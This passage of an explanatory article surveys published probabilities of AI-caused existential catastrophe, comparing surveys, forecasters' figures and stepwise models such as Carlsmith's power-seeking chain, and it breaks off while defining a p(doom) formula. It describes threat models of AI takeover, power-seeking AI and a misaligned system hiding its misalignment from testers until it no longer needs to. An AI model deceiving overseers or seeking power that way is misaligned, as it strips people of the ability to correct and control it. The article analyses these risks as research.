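# How likely is an AI existential catastrophe? Estimates with no added safety effort, a slowdown by leading labs, and global coordination

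## What the estimates measure and what the three trajectories are

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most give a single number, known as p(doom), and these numbers vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The figures are judgments or the output of models fitted to judgments, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

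Some of the spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from people answering different questions under the same name. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, an online compilation, warns that the estimates differ in what they count as doom, what period they cover, and what conditions they assume. The conditions alone can make a large difference. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a worked example that puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team there wrote the proposals, cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if the United States and China agree to slow down, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The outcomes do not match exactly,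 but most of the gap between 75% and 15% comes from different assumptions about how people respond.

### Four outcomes that share a name

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe. In human extinction, no humans are left alive. In irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but civilization has permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has lost any meaningful influence over where civilization goes and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be materially well off. Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some could adapt to almost anything.

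AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. An irreversible takeover is an existential catastrophe because it permanently disempowers humanity. It is hard to say exactly when a takeover begins. The AI Futures Project expects it to happen in many steps, each giving AI systems a little more power. Its candidate thresholds range from a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data center to more than a billion human deaths. It prefers the early thresholds because governments may have lost the power to intervene well before the late ones, though it admits that the early ones are still somewhat vague.

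A mass-casualty catastrophe is an event that kills a very large number of people, with the exact threshold set by whoever asks the question. Even an unprecedented one is not existential if humans survive, can restore enough of civilization, and keep a say in their own affairs.

Take an imaginary forecaster who sorts the coming century into 100 equally likely futures. The counts below are invented.

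| Kind of future | Futures out of 100 | Extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe | Mass-casualty catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control and everyone dies | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI systems take control for good, and people live on under them | 12 | no | yes | yes | no |
| A small group of people uses AI to seize power for good | 3 | no | no | yes | no |
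| A pandemic engineered with AI kills hundreds of millions, and civilization recovers | 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 72 | no | no | no | no |
| **Probability** | | **8%** | **20%** | **23%** | **13%** |

The same view of the future gives four defensible estimates, ranging from 8% to 23%. Side by side, the 8% and the 23% would seem to come from an optimist and a pessimist.

### Conditional and all-things-considered estimates

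A conditional estimate is the probability of an outcome given that a stated scenario happens. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the scenario. Then P(C | S) is the share of the futures containing S that also contain C. An all-things-considered estimate is one probability that averages over every scenario, weighted by how likely each is:

P(C) = P(C | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(C | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

The rule works only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities, so that the weights add up to 1.

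Suppose there were only two possible futures, a full-speed race with a 75% risk and a US–China agreement with a 15% risk. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of such an agreement at 5–20%. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of their plan, gives the individual authors' range as 3–15%. With a 10% chance of agreement, the overall risk is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 15%, or 69%. It falls to 63% if the chance of agreement is 20%, and to 45% if the chance is 50%. This calculation only combines other people's estimates. It leaves out every future between a race and an agreement, and it treats takeover and "total catastrophe" as the same thing.

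Under the same rule, two people can both give an overall estimate of 20% but disagree about how much the risk depends on the trajectory. One might expect a 60% risk in a race and 10% under an agreement, and think the agreement is four times as likely as the race. The other might expect a 20% risk in either case. Their survey answers would be identical, but only the first would think an agreement was worth pursuing to reduce the risk.

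Published figures are often given without specifying which kind they are. A well-known example is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that Ord had already allowed for a large effort to reduce the risk, and reads the 10% as conditional on that effort. Strictly, an estimate that allows for a likely effort is closer to a weighted average over possible futures, with most of the weight on those that include a large effort. But McAleese is still right that the 10% is not the risk of doing nothing, which he thinks would be far higher.

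The gap between two conditional estimates can differ from the effect of a policy. Governments might be more willing to sign an agreement after a frightening accident, or if they already trusted each other, and either circumstance could change the risk by itself. The difference between 75% and 15% may therefore include the effects of those circumstances as well as the effect of the agreement.

### The three trajectories

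**No added safety effort.** Developers race one another and either do no more safety work than they do now or do almost none. Authors do not always say which of these two conditions they mean. McAleese's guesses show how much the risk can differ between them. He puts it at perhaps 90% or higher if nobody had done any work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) before superintelligence arrived. For a superintelligence built in 2022, after the limited work done by then, he says 50%, and calls that very uncertain.

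Today's safety effort is well above zero, though most of it is voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices law. The baseline is still changing. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. As Gan (2026) observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so a world that goes no further than the accord still belongs to this trajectory.

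**Leading-lab slowdown.** The leading AI companies delay capabilities work to do safety work, without a binding international agreement. Their lead over the nearest rival limits how long they can do this without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies as a group lead China by about 4–8 months in raw capability. It thinks China would need around a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms.

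A slowdown can be voluntary, or a government can impose it. A company that slows down alone faces more immediate competition from domestic rivals than from China, and in Gan's economic model of the race, its rivals respond by slowing down too, but not by as much. Several leading companies could agree to slow down together, which helps as long as none of them defects. A government order binds every company in the country, so it removes the domestic race but not the foreign one. Government-imposed pacing in one country therefore lies between a leading-lab slowdown and global coordination. The AI Futures Project's figure of about 40% belongs to this intermediate condition and should not be quoted as the result of voluntary restraint, because it assumes American development under a regime of safety cases (structured arguments, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a set limit).

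**Global coordination.** The major powers, above all the United States and China, agree to limit AI development and verify each other's compliance. The definition includes verification because talks can fail over it, as they do in the failed-negotiation scenarios by Kokotajlo's team, where the United States will not let China check American compliance. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, while a slowdown by only one country could gain a year or so at most.

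Quite different agreements fit this description. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommended scenario, explicitly not a forecast, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while development continues more slowly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a stricter version called the Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk.

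It also matters whether an estimate assumes that governments sign an agreement or that they keep it. According to Friedman, the analysis behind *AI 2040* gives roughly a 48% chance that its agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. A risk estimate that assumes only that governments sign has to include those futures, so it will normally be higher than one that assumes ten years of compliance.

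### Postponed risk and removed risk

Each of these probabilities covers a period of time, even when its author does not state it. Suppose a dangerous AI system would arrive in five years and carry a 30% chance of catastrophe on arrival. If an agreement delays it by ten years, to year 15, the risk within the next ten years drops from 30% to zero. If nobody uses the delay to make the system safer, the eventual risk is still 30%, and the agreement has only postponed it. If a decade of alignment work halves the danger on arrival, the agreement has removed 15 percentage points of risk and postponed the other 15. A ten-year forecast would be zero in both cases.

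Postponement can be valuable because people get to live through the added years. It also has drawbacks, which McAleese explains using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A *step risk* is a spike of danger around one event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A *state risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Delay can reduce the step risk by allowing more research, but state risks keep accumulating because there is no aligned superintelligence to reduce them.

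McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by roughly one percentage point, which would bring his starting figure of 50% close to zero in about 50 years. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes come to only about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% per year, so a year of delay would lower AI risk by far more than the natural risk it added. Delay would raise the total risk if wars, engineered pathogens and other dangers of human origin together added more than about one percentage point a year. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress in alignment, for which he offers little evidence beyond his own judgment.

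Delay can also prolong exposure to AI itself. Suppose the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet, is 1% a month. Gan calculates that this gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over one year (1 − e^(−0.12)). If developers took three years to do the same work and the hazard stayed at 1% a month, the chance would rise to about 30%. Going slower lowers the total risk only if safety research reduces the monthly hazard fast enough to offset the extra months.

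The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Gan's estimate covers only the risk during takeoff, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, and he interprets the AI Futures Project's 75% as covering the same period. This in effect assumes that the danger is over once such an AI exists and is still under control. In *AI 2040*, development pauses at about that level in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence follows in 2040. A forecast for this scenario that ended in 2039 would omit the last and perhaps most dangerous step.

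### Misaligned AI, and what the estimates leave out

Most of these estimates, especially the conditional ones, concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first among five problems that superintelligence would bring, ahead of concentrated power, great-power war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or small rogue states. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present racing conditions. He argues that AI would advance too quickly and that developers would be relying on unfamiliar systems whose work is too complex for people to understand. He also doesn't expect a few months to be enough to solve the problem, partly because a capable system that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. Developers therefore cannot count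 on finding the fault in a test and fixing it. The three trajectories affect this danger directly because they differ in how much time and effort goes into alignment before each step up in capability.

Such estimates usually leave out misuse, war, and the seizure of power by a few people with obedient AI systems. An estimate of AI takeover alone would also leave out the slow disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to regain control.

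A policy can lower the danger that an estimate covers while raising others that it omits. Kokotajlo's team describes a variant of the slowdown, Plan B, in which the United States uses some of its lead for safety work and tries to degrade Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage, to stay ahead for longer. The extra months might well lower the chance of losing control of AI, but the sabotage could start a war, and an estimate of AI takeover alone would include only the first effect.

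## Expert surveys and published estimates

Few estimates of AI risk assume a particular response from governments and companies, so surveys are mostly evidence about all-things-considered risk. Surveys also show that informed people disagree widely and that the wording of a question can easily change their answers. Both problems affect conditional estimates too.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in autumn 2023, it contacted people who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% of them took part, or 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three questions about extinction. Each respondent saw at most one of the three.

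| What the respondent had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The outcome in each case is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to an existential catastrophe. Only one version sets a time limit, and none specifies what anyone does to reduce the risk.

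In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave higher answers to the question about losing control of AI than to the broader question about AI causing such an outcome. Their answers should have been lower, because loss of control is only one possible cause, alongside misuse and war. The 2023 samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so either respondents expect nearly all the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

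AI Impacts also asked 2,704 respondents, nearly everyone in the survey, to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, with human extinction as its example, again received a median of 5%, but a mean of only 9%. That assumption should, if anything, raise the risk. The mean may be lower because the format shows respondents the good outcomes next to the bad ones.

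AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the general question about existential catastrophe from AI, which set no time limit and named no mechanism, the mean estimate was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

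Opinion moved much less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as that share passes one half.

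The gap between mean and median comes from a minority with very high estimates. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. If the overall mean is about 18%, the averages of the four quarters must add up to about 73. The three less worried quarters add at least 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 to that sum and at most 1 + 10 + 25 = 36. The most worried quarter must then average between 37% and 62%, which accounts for at least half of the overall mean.

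The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure, or say that half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance. The median would stay the same if everyone above it said 100%. The mean gives full weight to the high estimates of a worried minority, including any entered carelessly. Because researchers disagree so much, the quartiles are more informative than either.

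The survey included one question about slowing down, but it measured preferences rather than risk. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Because this assumption rules out being overtaken by a rival, the question is closer to global coordination than to a slowdown by a few companies. In 2024, 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed, according to Portfolio. The share wanting *much* slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. Respondents were not asked how much safer they thought a slower world would be, which a conditional estimate would require.

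One small study used a question that did mention restraint. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered the general AI Impacts question with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The paper gives the added word as one possible reason. It also notes that people chose to attend, that they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and that more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Because of these other differences, nobody can isolate the effect of the added word.

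### Superforecasters, experts and the speed of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to have participants challenge one another's opinions, which ordinary surveys don't do. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI risk. Over several months the participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, read other teams' reasoning and argued with it. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

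Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The forecasts were unconditional, so each participant had to guess how people would respond to the risk.

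The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. If one group had just been missing a fact or argument that the other had, months of paid persuasion should have changed its estimates more. The two groups probably started from different assumptions about how fast AI would advance and how hard it is to kill everyone. The AI experts may have understood the danger better, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to become experts on its risks.

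The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public every few months. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years:

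| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans in cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The outcome is a mass-casualty catastrophe, which excludes a takeover in which few people die. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the columns for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low base.

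These estimates are conditional on how fast AI advances, whatever the cause. If progress is slow because current methods stop working, dangerous systems would be out of everyone's reach, and no policy would be needed to hold them back. If progress is slow because the United States and China have agreed to limit it, dangerous systems might be within reach of anyone who broke the agreement, and the risk would depend on whether the agreement held and what researchers did with the extra time. The 2% figure averages over both cases, so it is not an estimate of the risk under global coordination.

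The rapid scenario has a similar problem, because developers could make rapid progress by racing or by working together under strict safety rules. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. So the 10% estimate already allows for some response, and the risk with no added safety effort could be higher.

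According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. A reader of that announcement disputes whether the institute reported these answers correctly. If the probabilities are right and the moderate scenario carries a risk of 2% to 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This calculation mixes averages with medians and combines answers from different waves of the panel, so the result is useful only as an order of magnitude.

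LEAP also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid-progress scenario and about 30% in the slow-progress scenario. The figures for both scenarios imply roughly five percentage points of risk from other causes, so in the panel's view slower progress would remove most of the risk from AI and barely change the other risks.

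### Individual estimates and their conditions

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the following hundred years at 10%, already allowing for a serious safety effort. In 2022 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The team assumed that no other catastrophe would come before an AI capable of taking over, and set no condition about safety effort.

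In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". His estimate and Ord's both round to 10%, but Hubinger's is much more alarming because it counts only human extinction and covers a shorter period.

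Some coverage soon shortened the horizon of Hubinger's estimate from ten years to about four. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes it to "this decade", although the article itself gives it correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates his claim as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. His claim may have been confused with Coxon's statement, made the same week, that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

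Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He was endorsing a figure put to him, which is weaker evidence of his view than a number he had worked out himself. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no percentage but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers could take "meaningful" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

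Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom gave higher estimates. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the chance at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

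None of these recent figures, as reported, is conditional on a particular policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage, but according to International Business Times, he and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Someone could accept this conditional claim and still think the overall risk is low if they expected governments to prevent anyone from building such AI.

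At the other end, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has put the risk below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid strike. Part of his reasoning is that engineers will make advanced AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines, which is an optimistic forecast of the human response. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay argues more generally that some low estimates surely assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Citing those estimates as a reason not to regulate would then be circular.

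### Who answers

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, which would push the estimates up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI researchers may also be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve, which could push the estimates down. That optimism might lead them to predict powerful AI sooner, expect more benefit from it, or both.

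Grace and colleagues consider a 15% response rate normal for a large survey of specialists, and the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues adds checks for participation bias. Such checks can compare respondents with non-respondents by country or career stage, for example, but they cannot show what non-respondents think about extinction. The sample also probably under-represents an important group, researchers at frontier companies. Portfolio notes that these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to decide whom to invite.

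Estimates are higher in samples limited to people who work on AI safety. An older survey of technical safety and strategy researchers, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions. Both questions concerned a drastic loss of the future's value, which could include more than extinction or disempowerment. Palisade interviewed a still narrower group. It acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

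These specialists have thought about the problem for longer, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk before the survey also tended to give higher estimates of it. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and following the same people over time would be a better test.

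In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that existential risk is not what most of them worry about. This result and the AI Impacts estimates can both be true, because the UCL question showed what researchers think of first, while AI Impacts asked them how likely an outcome is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might still worry more about misinformation, which they expect to see this year.

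*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as in the fourth survey. This should not count as independent evidence, because the models learned from text written by people, very likely including articles about these surveys.

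### How well they forecast

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways, and gave some of them examples of very unlikely events with their odds. Those who saw the examples gave much lower estimates, and the largest gap between formats was a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues report this result and think quantitative training may protect AI researchers from the full effect. It probably does to some extent, but nobody has shown how much.

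Framing certainly has a large effect on AI researchers' answers to another question, when powerful AI will arrive. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. An error this large in the expected arrival date would carry over into any estimate of risk by a fixed date.

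By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to check the participants' accuracy. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, superforecasters more than experts.

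The institute also found that forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risk than the others. Their accuracy therefore doesn't help in choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates. This is disappointing, because superforecasters' main claim to authority on extinction is that they have been right about other things.

The AI Impacts respondents also appear to have underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals by about 2045. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians still have to check many of them, and OpenAI warns that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. If top journals accept even a few, AI will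 have reached the milestone almost two decades earlier than forecast.

In 2022 superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI progress, but on one measure they now expect it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a wave of LEAP in which superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

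If forecasters still underestimate the speed of AI progress, their overall risk estimates are probably too low given their own assumptions. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so anyone who accepts both estimates and raises the chance of rapid progress must also raise the overall risk. But the track record so far covers only forecasts of capability. Capability benchmarks don't measure how well humanity copes with the result, so this record gives no evidence on whether 10% is the right estimate of the risk under rapid progress.

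### Whether to use such numbers at all

Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim without data behind it, and distracts from what is going on in the industry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is similarly critical of the AI Impacts surveys and reports the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. The lack of data is the more serious objection, because whether the numbers distract people is a political question with no bearing on their accuracy. Nobody will be able to check extinction estimates the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain.

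Grace and her colleagues defend the survey modestly, calling the answers educated guesses to be combined with hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of professional forecasters. They also argue that averaging many noisy guesses can give a fairly accurate result. Averaging helps when the errors are independent and cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that critics have underrated the survey's robustness, since four differently worded questions gave similar answers. The medians were similar, each 5% or 10%, but the means ranged from 9% to 19%. All four questions also came from the same questionnaire, so they provide little evidence of how answers would change in a very different format.

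The case for LEAP's method is stronger because it scores its forecasters over time. Bloomberg calls the panel the best attempt it knows of for this reason, in an article that appears in Greek on Insider.gr as *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. The scores can show who is badly wrong about AI progress, even if they can't confirm anyone's estimate of extinction.

A government that allows AI development to continue without new rules is acting as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not it has written down a probability. Describing the risk in words is no safer than giving a number, because the words can be vague. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews in which 30.4% of 103 AI researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five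 years. A reader cannot tell whether "very plausible" means 5% or 60%.

The surveys support one fairly robust conclusion, that a large share of AI researchers do not consider the risk negligible. This holds under every wording AI Impacts has tried. Another commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since either is far too high to accept. That is a persuasive argument for acting, but the choice between policies depends on how far each would lower the risk, and the surveys offer very little evidence on that. The exceptions include an MIT-led study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which specifies a business-as-usual scenario but counts much smaller disasters.

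In the table below, only the entry from Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly specifies what developers do. None of the entries is conditional on a slowdown by leading companies or an agreement between the major powers.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Assumed human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey, general question | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Not specified |
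| AI Impacts, 2024 survey, general question | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Not specified |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Mean 50.5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Unclear: question contains the word "unimpeded" |
| Persuasion tournament, superforecasters | Median 0.38% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Not specified |
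| Persuasion tournament, AI experts | Median 3% | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Not specified |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow AI progress | Median 2% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Not specified |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid AI progress | Median 10% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Not specified |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe | About 100 years | Allows for a serious effort |
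| Samotsvety | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | Not specified |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | All humans killed | 10 years | Not specified |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | All humans killed | 10 years | Not specified |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No percentage: "everyone dies" | Extinction | None | Companies build superhuman AI with present methods |
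| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Extinction | None | Expects engineers to make AI safe |

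## Building a probability from a chain of steps

Most surveys ask only for a total probability. A forecaster can instead split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This rule is exact even when the steps influence one another. It suits conditional estimates because a policy usually affects only some of the steps, so a reader can change the probabilities of those steps and recalculate.

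### Six premises about power-seeking AI

An influential example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system could have reason to seek it even if its developers never intended that.

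| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
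| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the six original figures. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would be enough to double the total. When he used low-end values for every premise, he got about 1%, and with high-end values he got about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

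The 5% is an all-things-considered estimate because its premises already account for how Carlsmith expects people to respond. He gives the trillion-dollar failures a 35% chance of not happening, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and thinks people may act on the warning. If they do happen, he still gives the world a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that would have seemed out of the question before. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, which he compares to the response to climate change.

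A conditional estimate from this chain requires new probabilities for the premises that depend on the response. If people ignored every warning, for example, the fourth and fifth premises might rise to 90% each, an invented figure that would raise the total from 5% to 16%. A slowdown that developers spent on alignment research would mainly affect the third premise. If it halved that premise's probability, the total would also halve.

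### A formula with two routes to catastrophe

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a shorter chain that branches near the end:

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

- **p₁** is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, without their help.
- **p₂** is the probability, given its arrival, of an AI takeover, in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
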